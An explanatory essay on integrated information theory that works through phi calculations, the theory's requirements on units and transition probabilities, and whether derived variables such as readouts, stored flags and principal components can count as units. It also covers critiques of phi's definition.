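# Does integrated information (phi) apply to engineered or derived variables?

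## What phi measures and what it assumes about units

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first published in 2004 and has revised with colleagues since. Its central claim is that a physical system is conscious to the degree that its parts together constrain their own past and future. The theory's mathematical measure of this is integrated information, usually called phi.

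Computing phi requires only a set of variables and a table of probabilities for how they change from one moment to the next. The variables can be neurons, a "mood" flag in the code of a video game character, an average over a patch of cortex, or the members of a committee. Someone can therefore correctly compute phi for a program's internal score without knowing whether the value would bear on consciousness, even if IIT were true. Whether phi can be computed, whether the result means anything within IIT, and whether IIT is true are separate questions. The second depends on what IIT requires of the variables, and those requirements come from its account of experience.

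### From experience to cause and effect

In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) set out the version of the theory that most current work uses. They start from the fact that experience exists and then list five axioms, which are properties they take to be true of every conceivable experience. Each axiom has a corresponding postulate, which is a requirement on the substrate, or whatever set of physical units underlies the experience.

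| Property of experience | Requirement on the substrate |
|---|---|
| Existence: there is something | Its units can affect something and be affected |
| Intrinsicality: it is for the experiencer | It has causes and effects within itself |
| Information: it is this specific experience | Its present state points to one specific cause state and one specific effect state |
| Integration: it is a single whole | It does this as a whole, so that cutting it into parts loses something |
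| Exclusion: it has a definite border | It consists of one definite set of units, at one definite level of detail |
| Composition: it has structure | Subsets of its units have causes and effects of their own, and these overlap |

Albantakis and colleagues consider space, time, a sense of self and mood as possible axioms, but reject each one because people can conceive of experiences without it. So naming a variable after a feeling does not give it any standing in the theory.

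The step from the left column to the right is what Albantakis and colleagues call an inference to a good explanation, not a proof. The axioms also vary more in quality than the table suggests. In *Integrated information theory*, a review sympathetic to the theory but critical of its mathematics, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) point out that exclusion is not obvious from introspection, though they find it a reasonable assumption. This matters because exclusion disqualifies most candidate systems.

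IIT uses "physical" in an unusual sense. Something exists physically if it can "take and make a difference", meaning that an experimenter can change it by changing other things, and can change other things by changing it. The theory calls this ability cause-effect power, and nothing else about the thing matters. *Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) even identifies a physical system with its table of transition probabilities, with no mass, charge or spin underneath. On this view, a silicon switch and a neuron with the same table are equivalent in the theory, and what a variable represents to its designer is irrelevant. But the table has to describe what happens when somebody actually manipulates the system.

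### Units and the transition table

A unit is an element whose state someone can set and whose effects they can then observe. Its state is its condition at a given moment, such as on or off. Time runs in discrete steps.

This table is called the transition probability matrix, or TPM. To build one, an experimenter sets all the units to some combination of states, lets one time step pass, and records their new states. The experimenter repeats this many times to get the probability of each next state, then does the same for every other starting combination. Ten on-off units have 1,024 possible combinations, so their TPM has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, or about a million entries.

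Setting the states is essential because watching them can't show whether one unit affects another. Suppose a hidden third factor drives two lamps, so that they always blink together. Someone who only watches will find that each lamp predicts the other perfectly, but someone who switches one lamp by hand will find that this has no effect on the other. For the same reason, the calculation gives every present state equal weight, including states that the system rarely enters in ordinary operation.

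IIT assumes that the finest units, which it calls micro units, each have exactly two states and that an experimenter can set those states by intervention. It also assumes that, given the present state of all the units, each unit's next state is independent of the others' next states.

Marshall and colleagues defend the two-state rule by arguing that a unit with three states would need an internal mechanism to distinguish the second state from the third, so it would not be the finest unit. They add that a unit with arbitrarily many states could contain arbitrarily large amounts of cause-effect power that no test based on cutting connections between units could detect.

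The independence assumption, which statisticians call conditional independence, has a simple form. If *u* is the present state of all the units and *u′* the next one, then

p(u′ | u) = p(u′₁ | u) × p(u′₂ | u) × … × p(u′ₙ | u)

IIT assumes a complete model, in which no unit acts on another instantaneously, so the units' next states are independent given the present state. Suppose that, given the present state, two units each have a 0.95 chance of being on next. Both should then be on with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. If an experimenter finds them both on 95% of the time and both off the other 5%, the model is missing a common influence or an interaction faster than its time step. Marshall and colleagues note that quantum systems may be an exception, since even a complete description of them may not make the units independent.

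These are assumptions about an ideal description. Albantakis and colleagues concede that in practice a causal model will be neither complete nor at the finest level. (IIT also allows coarser macro units, made from several micro units or several time steps, under conditions of their own.)

If the candidate system is a few units in a larger network, the rest are background units, which influence the candidate without counting as part of it. To calculate effects, one holds the background units fixed in their present state. To calculate causes, one averages over their possible states one step earlier, weighting each by its probability given the network's present state. *Glossary of IIT Terms* (Grasso, Juel and colleagues, 2024) lists the oxygenated blood supply and the state of the thalamus's sensory relay cells as likely background conditions for the conscious part of a human brain. Phi is always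 relative to this background and can change when the background does.

### Phi for a single unit

System integrated information (φs) determines whether a system qualifies as conscious. The smallest case is a single unit in state *s*.

For each state *e* that the unit might be in next, the effect value is

p(e | s) × log₂ [ p(e | s) / p(e) ]

p(e | s) comes from the TPM, and p(e) is the average of that probability over all the unit's possible present states. The logarithm measures how far being in *s* raises the chance of *e* above the average. The factor in front shrinks the result when the probability is spread over several possible next states. One calculates this for every *e* and keeps the largest value.

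The cause value runs the other way. For each state *c* that the unit might have been in one step earlier, it is

p(c | s) × log₂ [ p(s | c) / p(s) ]

The TPM supplies p(s | c), the probability that *c* leads to *s*, and p(s) is its average over all possible earlier states. If each earlier state is assigned equal probability, Bayes' rule gives the backward probability p(c | s) as p(s | c) divided by its sum over all those states. Again one keeps the largest value. A single unit has no parts to separate, so its φs is the smaller of the effect value and the cause value.

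Now take a unit with two states that keeps its state with probability 0.95 and switches with probability 0.05, and suppose it is on. The chance that it will be on next is 0.95. Had it been off, the chance would have been 0.05, so the average is 0.5. The effect value for "on" is

0.95 × log₂ (0.95 / 0.5) = 0.95 × 0.926 = 0.880

The value for "off" is negative, so "on" has the larger value. The cause side gives the same numbers, because a unit that is on now was on one step ago with probability 0.95, so φs = 0.880. Albantakis and colleagues state such values in ibits to show that they do not add up the way ordinary bits do. Under these formulas, φs is 1 for a unit that never switches and 0 for one that flips a fair coin at every step.

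The cause and effect values can differ. Suppose the unit still stays on with probability 0.95 but also turns on from off with probability 0.60. Its being on now gives little information about its past, because it was likely to turn on or stay on from either earlier state. The effect value is 0.28 and the cause value is 0.18, so φs is the smaller value, 0.18. Albantakis and colleagues justify taking the minimum by what they call the principle of minimal existence. On this principle, a unit that has little effect on itself can't make up for it by having a strong cause within itself, or the reverse, so the weaker side sets the limit.

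The arithmetic is the same whether the unit is a relay, a neuron or a line in a configuration file. Anyone who can supply the four probabilities can calculate the 0.880. The calculation does not show whether those probabilities describe a real unit, whether they came from intervention, or whether the unit stands alone or is part of a larger system.

### Several units and the weakest link

For several units, the same formulas apply to the state of the whole set and give a quantity called intrinsic information. φs also requires integration, meaning that the set acts as a whole, which is tested by cutting the set into parts.

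A partition divides the set into parts and replaces some of the connections between them with noise, so the unit at the receiving end behaves as if the cut input were random. The resulting loss measures how much less probable the system's effect state becomes, and how much less probable its cause state makes the present one. It is calculated with the formula above, using the probability after the cut in place of the average. If the cut changes nothing, the loss is zero and the set is not a single whole.

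Two pairs of units show the difference. In one pair, each unit keeps its own state with probability 0.95 and ignores its neighbour. In the other pair, each unit takes over its *neighbour's* state with probability 0.95. Let all the units be on. Either pair will be on again in the next step with probability 0.9025, against an average of 0.25, and so both pairs have the same intrinsic information: 0.9025 × log₂ 3.61, or 1.67 ibits. (This is a bit less than twice 0.880, because of the factor in front of the logarithm.)

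Cutting between the two units that don't affect each other makes no difference, so the pair's φs is 0 and it exists only as two separate units with a φs of 0.880 each. In the pair that swaps states, cutting one link makes one unit's next state equally likely to be on or off, which lowers the probability of "both on" to 0.475 and loses 0.84 ibits. Cutting both links loses 1.67 ibits.

Albantakis and colleagues calculate φs from the minimum partition, the cut at the system's weakest link. To find it, they divide the loss from each cut by the number of possible connections the cut severs. Otherwise, cutting a single unit off a large system would look like the weakest link merely because it severs few connections. In the swapping pair, one cut loses 0.84 over one connection and the other loses 1.67 over two. These tie, and the rule for ties is to use the partition with the larger total loss,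 so the pair's φs is 1.67.

Cuts also have a direction. If A influences B but B does not influence A, cutting from B to A changes nothing, so φs is zero. It is also zero for any network in which influence flows only forward, however large the network or sophisticated its output.

### Complexes, and the difference between φs and Φ

According to IIT, a system is conscious only if it is a complex, which means it has a higher φs than any set of units that overlaps with it. A φs above zero isn't enough, because many overlapping sets can have positive values at once and exclusion permits only one of them to be a complex.

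Albantakis and colleagues illustrate this with a network of three units. All three together have a φs of 0.13, one of the units alone has 0.04, and a pair of them has 0.17. The pair is the complex because its φs is higher than that of any set that overlaps it. According to the theory, the trio has no consciousness, despite its φs of 0.13. One then removes the pair and searches what remains for further complexes, so complexes never overlap.

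The search grows quickly, since twenty units already have over a million subsets. It also covers different levels of detail. To count as a complex, a system of neurons must have higher phi than any overlapping system of molecules or brain regions. People tend to report phi for one set of variables in isolation, but that value cannot establish consciousness, even for someone who fully accepts IIT. Grasso and colleagues allow that something, such as a rock, can hold together physically without being a complex.

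Subsets of a complex's units have causes and effects within it, and each link between a cause and an effect is a distinction. A relation exists where the causes or effects of several distinctions overlap in the same units in the same state. Each distinction and relation has its own integrated information, and the sum of these values is structure integrated information, written Φ. IIT 4.0 uses φs to determine which system is conscious and Φ to quantify its consciousness.

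φs and Φ measure different things and should not be compared. They are easy to confuse because the notation has changed. Papers that use version 3.0 of the theory write Φ for the irreducibility of a system, which is closer to what φs measures now. Barrett and colleagues suggest describing conscious states with several quantities, rather than treating Φ alone as a measure of how conscious a system is. They also argue that Φ is not well-defined for real physical systems, a problem that starts with the transition table.

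### One unit, two values

IIT's measure, phi, changed between versions 1.0 and 4.0 of the theory, and again in 2026. In *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026) start from a unit that always keeps its state. An experimenter can set the unit to on or off, but left to itself it can only stay in the state it is in. They argue that without alternatives it cannot make a difference to itself. The 2023 formula nevertheless gives it the highest score a single unit can get.

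Their fix requires a system to leave other states open as well as raise the probability of a particular state. They measure how far it leaves other states open by −log₂ of the probability of the particular state, and the new φs is never larger than this value. For the unit that keeps its state 95% of the time, −log₂ 0.95 is 0.074, so its φs drops from 0.880 to 0.074. The highest φs such a unit can have is now 0.427, when it keeps its state about 74% of the time. The swapping pair's φs falls from 1.67 to 0.15.

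The revision can reverse the ranking of two systems. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) compares a deterministic system of four units with a copy in which one noisy unit reaches its expected state only 60% of the time. The deterministic system has the higher intrinsic information, 4 against 1.95. Under the 2026 condition, the deterministic system has 0 and the noisy copy has about 0.74.

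This is a large change for digital systems, because engineers design them to keep stored values stable. It does not necessarily make phi zero for every computer, since Mayner and colleagues also argue that a coarse unit can have open alternatives when many fine-grained states correspond to one coarse state. But a phi value is nearly useless unless its definition is named, because φs for the same unit in the same state is 0.880 under one definition and 0.074 under another.

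### The dispute over the theory

Researchers still dispute whether IIT is true, sometimes bitterly. In 2025, a group of critics published under the collective name IIT-Concerned, and Tononi and colleagues published a defense of it. Barrett and colleagues cite both as signs of how controversial the theory is.

The best-known technical objection comes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. According to the forum post *Fixed Buckets Can't (Phenomenally) Bind*, he noticed that a flat grid of XOR gates (simple logic elements that output 1 when their two inputs differ) has a high Φ, possibly higher than a human brain's, even when every gate is idle at 0. Aaronson thinks this counts against the theory. But IIT's account of why visual experience feels spatial relies on networks of neurons with grid-like connections, and Barrett and colleagues list that account among the theory's achievements.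 The two camps therefore mostly agree about what the theory implies for grids and disagree about whether to believe it. Under the 2026 revision, a perfectly deterministic grid has a φs of zero, though real gates are never perfectly deterministic.

Barrett and colleagues discuss a distinction between strong and weak IIT. Strong IIT is the claim that consciousness is identical to the theory's quantities, everywhere and in any material. Weak IIT is only the claim that measures like phi track consciousness in particular experimental settings. They think weak IIT is enough to explain the theory's main successes with brain recordings. Weak IIT doesn't cover mood flags or committees, so anyone who treats a phi value for one of these as evidence about consciousness has to accept strong IIT.

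## Deciding whether a variable can be a unit at all

Even if we accept strong IIT, a phi value is meaningful only if the variables used to calculate it are units. Many of the variables people use are not units, and we can usually tell before calculating anything.

The definition of a unit suggests two questions about any proposed variable. Can it be set while the other variables in the model are held fixed, and does setting it change anything later? The variable must also not duplicate another. Marshall and colleagues require that the same cause-effect power never be counted more than once within a system, which rules out a variable whose power already belongs to others in the model.

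Passing these checks only makes a variable a candidate. Grasso and colleagues count any set of things that one can observe and manipulate as a candidate, and most candidates are later ruled out because a competing one has a higher φs.

### Five kinds of variable

| Kind of variable | Can someone set it while holding the others? | Does setting it change anything later? | Does it duplicate another variable's power? |
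|---|---|---|---|
| A physical element, such as a neuron or a relay | Yes | Yes, if something responds to it | Only if the model also includes its parts |
| A function of the states of physical elements, such as "at least three of these five neurons are firing" | Only by setting the elements | Yes, if later events depend on it | Yes, if the model also includes the elements |
| A value stored in memory, such as a saved mood flag | Yes, by overwriting it | Yes, if a later step reads it | Only if the model also includes the memory cells that hold it |
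| A readout calculated from other variables in the model at the same moment | No | Nothing beyond what those variables do | Yes, completely |
| A statistical summary, such as a principal component | Often not, and the instruction may be ambiguous | It depends on how one sets it | Yes, if the model also includes the data it summarises |

A variable's name does not show which row it belongs in. Suppose a game has a variable called "mood" that becomes hostile when a character's health is low and the player is near. Mood is a readout of health and distance if the program recalculates it each time it is needed, but a stored value if the program saves it and uses it in the next frame.

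The row a variable belongs in can also depend on what else is in the model. "At least three of these five neurons are firing" is a readout if the model also includes the five neurons. If the variable *replaces* them, it no longer duplicates anything and may qualify as a macro unit, under conditions that Marshall and colleagues set out separately.

### Why a readout fails

Let X and Y be two fair coins, both flipped at every time step, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Let M be "X and Y", so M is 1 at a given time step if both coins show heads at that step, and 0 otherwise.

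The present state makes no difference to the coins, so one can check IIT's independence assumption from the plain probabilities. M is never 0 when both coins show heads, so

P(X=1, Y=1, M=0) = 0

But multiplying the separate probabilities gives

P(X=1) × P(Y=1) × P(M=0) = 1/2 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/16

So the assumption fails by a large margin. Four of the eight combinations of X, Y and M can never occur, yet the multiplication rule gives them a total probability of 3/8.

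M also fails the test of being settable, because the only way to change M is to change X or Y. The transition table for X, Y and M needs eight rows. To fill in the row for X=1, Y=1, M=0, an experimenter would have to turn both coins to heads and then set M to 0 without changing either coin. No experiment can do this, and the same problem leaves four of the eight rows empty. Whatever follows from M being 1 also already follows from X and Y both being 1, so including M would count their causal power twice.

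A variable can fail the independence test without being a readout. *Conditional Independence*, a page in the documentation for PyPhi, the software that Marshall and colleagues use to calculate phi, describes two units, A and B, that stay as they are when they match. When they differ, there is a 50% chance that both flip. If A is on and B is off, the next state is equally likely to be the same or the reverse. The multiplication rule would give each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4, including both on and both off, which never follow from that state.

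This model is missing a unit, so the documentation adds a third, C, which is a fair coin. When A and B differ, they flip if C is on and keep their states if C is off. With C included, the present state fully determines the next state of A and B, and the larger table passes. With X, Y and M, the remedy is instead to remove M.

PyPhi does not always catch the problem. If someone enters the full table, with a probability for every combination of next states, PyPhi rejects a table that breaks the rule. But it also accepts a shorter format that lists only each unit's own probability of being on next. This format cannot represent dependence between units, so the program assumes there is none. If someone enters 0.5 for X, 0.5 for Y and 0.25 for M, PyPhi analyzes three independent units without warning that this system differs from the original.

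A readout can pass the independence test. According to PyPhi's documentation, every deterministic table passes, because when each next state is certain there is no randomness left for the units to share. Suppose X and Y are no longer coins and instead swap values at every step, while M is still "X and Y" at the same moment. Swapping never changes whether both are on, so M behaves like an AND gate that reads X and Y and responds one step later. Recordings of the two systems would look the same after the first step. An experimenter could tell them apart only by holding X and Y on and trying to force M off, which is possible with the gate but not with the readout. The independence test is worth running, but it doesn't show whether someone can set the variable.

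### What changes when M is stored

If a small circuit instead computes "X and Y" from the coin flips and stores the answer in M for use at the next step, M holds the result for the previous pair of flips. The state X=1, Y=1, M=0 now occurs in 3/16 of all steps, as the multiplication rule predicts. An experimenter can impose all eight starting combinations, and the table passes the test.

M still does nothing, because nothing reads it. Albantakis and colleagues contrast IIT with a passage in Plato's *Sophist*, which grants real existence to anything that can act on something *or* be affected by something. IIT requires both. The unread M responds to the coins but affects nothing, so every system that includes it has a φs of zero. (The glossary by Grasso and colleagues says "or" in its entry on physicalism, but elsewhere it states the stricter rule, and the calculation follows the stricter rule.)

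If X copies M's value with probability 0.95 instead of flipping a coin, X and M affect each other. When X, Y and M are all on, the pair of X and M has a φs of 0.88 ibits under the 2023 formula and at most 0.07 under the 2026 revision. When Y is off, M will be off next whatever X does, so X has no effect on M and the pair's φs is zero. Y is still a coin that nothing influences, so it can only be a background unit.

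The expression "X and Y" is the same in all three versions. M fails as a readout, passes as a stored value but contributes nothing when nobody reads it, and becomes part of an integrated pair once X reads it. So a variable's formula, taken from a paper or a line of code, is not enough to judge it. One also needs to know where its value is kept and what uses it. (In a real computer, the transistors that hold the value are candidates too, and they may have the better claim.)

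### Components and coordinates

Principal component analysis is a common way to summarise recordings from many neurons. It finds weighted sums of the original variables that capture as much of the variation as possible. These components are uncorrelated in the data, so they look like good independent units.

Suppose two neurons, each recorded as 1 when firing and 0 when silent, vary equally and tend to fire together. Apart from a scaling factor, their two principal components are the sum and the difference of these values. The sum can be 0, 1 or 2, and the difference can be −1, 0 or 1. If the sum is 1, exactly one neuron is firing, so the difference can't be 0. An experimenter therefore can't raise the sum from 0 to 1 while holding the difference at 0.

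The independence assumption can fail here as well. If each of the two neurons has an independent 50% chance of firing next, their sum has a 50% chance of being 1 and their difference has a 50% chance of being 0. If the sum and difference were independent, there would be a 25% chance of both happening together, but they never do. The sum and difference are uncorrelated, but that isn't enough to make them independent.

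The instruction "set the sum to 1" is also incomplete, because either neuron could fire to produce that sum. If only the first neuron connects to a third, the effect on the third depends on which one fires. With hundreds of neurons, very many firing patterns can give nearly the same value of a component but have different effects.

A component has many possible values but a unit has two, so an analyst has to choose a threshold, and each threshold gives a different variable. The component's weights also depend on the recordings used to calculate them, so a new recording session can change the component even though the neurons' wiring is the same. Marshall and colleagues mention dimensionality reduction as an aim of other frameworks for studying different scales. They distinguish those aims from IIT's aim of finding what exists for the system itself.

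An embedding coordinate is one of the numbers that locate an item, such as a word or a brain state, in an abstract space. If an analyst calculates the coordinate afterwards to map the data, it has the same problems as a principal component. But it belongs with the stored values if a running program stores it and a later step reads it, because someone can then overwrite it and observe the effect.

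### Descriptions that an observer chooses

IIT calls a description extrinsic when it depends on an outside observer's choices, and intrinsic when it captures what the system is for itself. It separates the two because observers can describe a system in too many ways. Four on-off elements have 16 joint states. A formula in Marshall and colleagues gives 65,534 ways to sort those states into "on" and "off" to make a single new variable, even ignoring time. If the phi of any such variable could settle whether the four elements are conscious, the answer would depend on which variable someone chose. Albantakis and colleagues therefore require that the quantity and quality of a system's existence be independent of observers and not arbitrary.

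Researchers still have to start from a description that they chose. Grasso and colleagues say that in IIT the units and their level of detail are working assumptions, which later findings can revise. A description is intrinsic if it wins the comparison with all the others that cover the same elements, even if researchers chose it.

A description that loses the comparison can still be useful. Marshall and colleagues suggest that synapses, ion channels and proteins are probably "extrinsic units" in the brain. They say neuroscientists need such units to understand how the brain works. They also allow an experimenter to use coarse variables with more than two states. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory: A Consciousness-First Approach to What Exists*, treat apples, tables and planets similarly, as things that probably hold together well but exist only for something else.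 Grasso and colleagues describe chess sets and sports teams as existing extrinsically, as concepts in a conscious being's mind.

IIT's sense of "physical", which Grasso and colleagues distinguish from materialism, differs from the everyday sense, in which software, social facts and mathematical abstractions count as non-physical. In IIT's sense, a saved mood flag that changes a character's next action is physical, even though it is software. The readout M is not a further physical thing beside X and Y, even if X and Y are metal switches. Within IIT, the answer to whether phi applies to non-physical variables is therefore automatically no, so it is more useful to ask what power a particular variable has of its own.

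### Is it enough to be causally effective?

A serious objection to all of this is that scientists often treat high-level variables as causes, and they seem right to. The temperature of a room causes a thermostat to switch off the heating. Nobody can change the temperature while keeping every molecule's motion the same, but it would be odd to conclude that temperature causes nothing.

Interventionism, a theory of causation, supports this practice. It holds that X causes Y when Y changes under a suitable manipulation of X (Woodward, 2021, *Downward Causation Defended*). This definition does not require X to be small or fundamental.

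The opposing view is the causal exclusion argument. If a high-level property, such as a mental state, depends on a physical basis, such as a brain state, and that basis is enough to produce the effect, the high-level property seems to have no causal role left. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that such arguments hold the wrong things fixed. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, adds that requiring the low-level basis to stay unchanged would make every high-level variable causally inert by definition. Changing the temperature, for example, partly consists of changing how the molecules move.

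Woodward (2020), in *Downward Causation and Levels*, limits which high-level variables qualify by using a relation called conditional causal independence. Roughly, once the value of the high-level variable is given, further changes in the low-level details make no difference to the effect. Temperature meets this standard for the thermostat, because any arrangement of molecules at 22 degrees has the same result.

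M can meet it too. Suppose a lamp lights one step after X and Y are both on. When M is 0, the lamp stays off whether X, Y or both are off. An interventionist can therefore say that M controls the lamp, even though M failed as a unit beside X and Y. These results are consistent because Woodward lets X and Y change along with M, while a table that lists all three as units requires varying M on its own.

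IIT's method for manipulating a high-level variable matches Woodward's. Marshall and colleagues set a coarse unit by setting its parts, giving equal weight to every combination of the parts' states that corresponds to the chosen state. To set M to 0, one would use the three combinations in which at least one coin shows tails, each a third of the time. Woodward's argument is a good reason to let M replace X and Y in a model, but it doesn't support listing M as a third unit next to them.

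Philosophers have not settled whether the interventionist defence works. Michael Baumgartner argues that interventionism is incompatible with non-reductive physicalism, the view that mental properties depend on physical ones without being identical to them. An intervention on a variable should affect the outcome only through that variable, but anything that changes a high-level variable also changes its physical basis. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, develop what they consider the strongest version of the interventionist exclusion argument and propose a way around it.

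A criticism that matters more for phi comes from Franklin-Hall (2016), who argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’* that Woodward's original account doesn't effectively constrain which variables can be used. She argues that the account therefore either gives no reason to prefer high-level explanations to low-level ones or favors explanations at too high a level. If this is right, causal effectiveness alone can't identify the correct variables, even for explanation.

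For an interventionist, molecules and temperature can both be causes, in models that serve different purposes. Under IIT, both can be useful to an observer, but IIT's exclusion postulate allows at most one of them to exist for the system itself. The level that exists need not be the smallest. Tononi and Boly hold that "only what exists can cause", and conclude that people, rather than their neurons, cause their actions. This is nearly the reverse of the usual exclusion argument, which favours the physical basis.

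This answer depends heavily on exclusion, and someone who rejects that postulate has little reason to deny full standing to an effective high-level variable. But rejecting it would not give them an argument that the variable is conscious, since interventionism is an account of causation, not experience. If overwriting a mood flag changes what a game character does next, the flag has causal power in the ordinary sense and passes the first check for being a unit. Calculating a phi value for it still requires the full table of transition probabilities.

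## Obtaining the transition probabilities

Suppose a game character has two stored flags, one for its mood (hostile or calm) and one for its weapon (drawn or sheathed), and the program uses the current values of both to set each flag in the next frame. The transition table has four rows, one for each combination of the flags. Filling it in is easy. The same steps apply to a brain, though carrying them out there is close to impossible.

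### Filling in the table

The experimenter first chooses the states and the time step. For the flags, the program determines both, because each flag has two values and updates every frame.

In other cases, the choice of time step can change the answer. Take a unit that keeps its state with probability 0.95 at each step. Over ten steps it may flip several times, and it ends in its original state with probability 0.674. Treating those ten steps as one lowers φs from 0.880 to 0.29 under the 2023 formula, but raises it from 0.074 to 0.29 under the 2026 revision. IIT's rule is to start from the finest step at which anyone can manipulate and observe the units, and to treat longer steps as coarser grains that must pass their own tests.

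Next, the experimenter sets the flags to each combination in turn, including those that never occur in play, such as a calm character with a drawn weapon. Every combination gets equal weight in the calculation. Researchers who study causation write the resulting probabilities as p(u′ | do(u)), where "do" means that somebody set the state *u* instead of waiting for it to occur. Marshall and colleagues assume that, for micro units, these probabilities equal the ordinary p(u′ | u), because their micro model omits nothing that could influence the units.

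The experimenter then lets one frame pass, records both flags, and repeats this many times for each row. An estimate of 0.90 from 200 trials has a standard error of about 0.02. At 200 trials per row, ten units need about 205,000 trials and twenty units need about 210 million.

The last step is to check independence, which requires recording the flags together. Suppose that 200 trials from "hostile, drawn" give these counts in two different programs:

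| Next state | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile, drawn | 162 | 180 |
| Hostile, sheathed | 18 | 0 |
| Calm, drawn | 18 | 0 |
| Calm, sheathed | 2 | 20 |

In both programs, each flag keeps its value 90% of the time. Independent flags should both keep their values in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of trials, or 162 out of 200, which matches program 1. In program 2 the flags always change together, so the model is missing something that acts on both. Recording the flags separately would give the same numbers for both programs.

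### Why watching is not enough

Many published transition tables come from recordings of a system running on its own. Phi calculated from such a table can be high even when the units have no effect on each other, as with two lamps driven by the same hidden source.

Suppose two units, A and B, each copy a third unit, C, one step later. C keeps its value with probability 0.9 and flips with probability 0.1. Someone who records only A and B will find that they always match. When both are on, they are both on again at the next step 90% of the time and both off 10%, as in program 2.

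A also predicts B. A's present value is C's previous value, B's next value will be C's present value, and these two values of C agree 90% of the time. Without any information, B's next value is equally likely to be on or off, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Given A, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits

A's present state carries 0.531 bits about B's next state. But if an experimenter sets A, B doesn't change, because B only copies C. Setting B doesn't change A either. The pair {A, B} therefore has a φs of zero. The only set of units with a positive φs is C by itself, with 0.76 ibits under the 2023 formula and 0.15 under the 2026 revision.

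The recording also leaves half of the pair's table empty, because A and B never differ. An analyst has to guess what would happen if they did. One guess is that each unit takes over the other's value with probability 0.9, which gives a φs of 1.37 under the 2023 formula and 0.30 under the revision. Another is that each unit keeps its own value with probability 0.9, which gives zero. Both guesses match how often each unit keeps its value in the recording, so more recording would not help the analyst choose between them.

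Intervention helps even if the experimenter doesn't know about C. Whatever values she gives A and B, both will be on next in about half the trials and both off in the rest. All four rows of the table are the same, so neither A nor B affects itself or the other. The independence check fails because A and B always match afterwards, which is a sign that a unit is missing.

(Once C is in the model, it is a background unit for the pair. If C's past state is uncertain, averaging over it can make A and B look correlated. Marshall and colleagues avoid this by averaging each unit's probabilities separately and then multiplying the results.)

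Recordings also give states the wrong weights. The unit that stays on with probability 0.95 and turns on from off with probability 0.60 had a φs of 0.18 when on, under the 2023 formula. Left alone, it is on 92% of the time. Using these observed frequencies in the same calculation lowers φs to 0.04, because the unit was already likely to be on.

IIT can't use observed frequencies as transition probabilities, even though they describe what the system really does. *The Φ measure of integrated information is not well-defined* (Barrett and Mediano, 2019) explains that a system's statistics can change the moment a recording ends, so nobody can know that the recording captured everything the system could have done. Many practical variants of phi use observed frequencies anyway. This makes them usable on brain recordings, but they are different measures from IIT's phi.

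### A variable with a memory

Even if someone can set a derived variable, its transition probabilities may not be uniquely defined. For example, suppose a system cycles through three states, from a to b to c and back to a. A derived variable D is 0 when the system is in a or b, and 1 when it is in c. A recording of D reads 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, and so on.

After a 1, the next value is always 0. After a 0, it is 0 half of the time and 1 half of the time. The sequence is deterministic, even though this looks random. If the value before the present 0 was 1, the system is in a and the next value will be 0. If it was also 0, the system is in b and the next value will be 1.

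A description is Markovian if the present state alone fixes the probabilities of the next one. D is not Markovian, because its previous value adds information that its present value lacks. We can detect this by using the one-step table to predict two steps ahead. If D starts at 0, the table gives a 1/4 chance that it will be 1 two steps later. The actual chance is 1/2, because the system reaches c in two steps if it starts in a but not if it starts in b.

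Intervention doesn't solve the problem by itself, because "set D to 0" could mean setting the system to a or to b. D's next value is certain either way, but it is 0 in one case and 1 in the other.

D has a memory because it omits part of the system's state. Two on-off units, X and Y, can produce the same cycle if X copies Y, and Y turns on only when both units were off. Starting with both off, the pair goes to "only Y on", then to "only X on", then back to both off. If we call these states a, b and c, in that order, D is the state of X. The present states of X and Y together determine what happens next, but the present state of X alone does not, so X viewed on its own has a memory.

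Some groupings of states create no memory. For example, if a system cycles through four states, a variable that is 0 in the first and third and 1 in the second and fourth alternates, so its present value determines the next. A grouping creates no memory if all the states within each group have the same probability of moving to any given group.

### The objection that phi is undefined

Barrett and Mediano argue that phi has no definite value for variables like D. Calculating phi requires the probability of the next state given the present one. For a variable with memory, that probability depends on which histories led to the present state and how often, and IIT does not specify a distribution over histories. They made this argument against IIT 3.0, and Barrett and colleagues restated it for IIT 4.0 in April 2026.

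Exclusion requires comparing φ across all grains, so the critics conclude that a single non-Markovian grain leaves the answer for the whole system undefined. Such grains are common. Barrett and Mediano cite evidence of memory in brain activity at scales from electrical signals at the scalp to currents through channels in a cell's membrane.

They raise a similar problem for continuous variables, such as the voltage across a neuron's membrane. Giving all states equal weight is impossible if the range has no limits. If the probability is spread evenly from −100 to 100 millivolts, each millivolt gets 0.005. Each doubling of the range halves this number, and with no limits it would have to be zero everywhere. A voltage can't be infinite, but nobody can say exactly where its range ends, and the result depends on the limits one chooses.

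Barrett and Mediano argue that solving this by dividing the range into a finite number of bins would require a non-arbitrary way to choose the bins and a proof that phi does not grow without limit as the bins get finer.

To handle memory, they consider treating all past histories as equally likely, calculating phi, and checking whether the result settles down as the histories get longer. For D, going back one step gives an even chance after a 0, but going back two steps brings in histories that the cycle can't produce, such as three 0s in a row.

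The repair fails more clearly for a random walk. Suppose that a number S goes up or down by 1 at each step with equal probability, and X is on whenever S is above some threshold. If X is on now, will it be on next? When S is just above the threshold, the chance is 1/2. When S is higher than that, X is certain to stay on. So the answer depends on how far above the threshold S is likely to be. If S is equally likely to have any of the first ten values above the threshold, X stays on with probability 0.95. With a hundred values, the probability is 0.995. A longer history allows S to have wandered further, and no even distribution exists over infinitely many values. (The probabilities do approach 1, but that would describe a variable that never turns off, and a random walk always comes back eventually.)

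*The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory* (Kleiner and Tull, 2020) generalizes IIT to any class of systems for which one can define states, subsystems, ways of cutting, and causes and effects. Version 3.0, with its transition table, is a special case. One of their aims is to free the theory from assumptions that Barrett and Mediano identified. According to Barrett and colleagues, Kleiner and Tull suggest handling systems with a memory by using a system's entire future course as well as its immediate next state.

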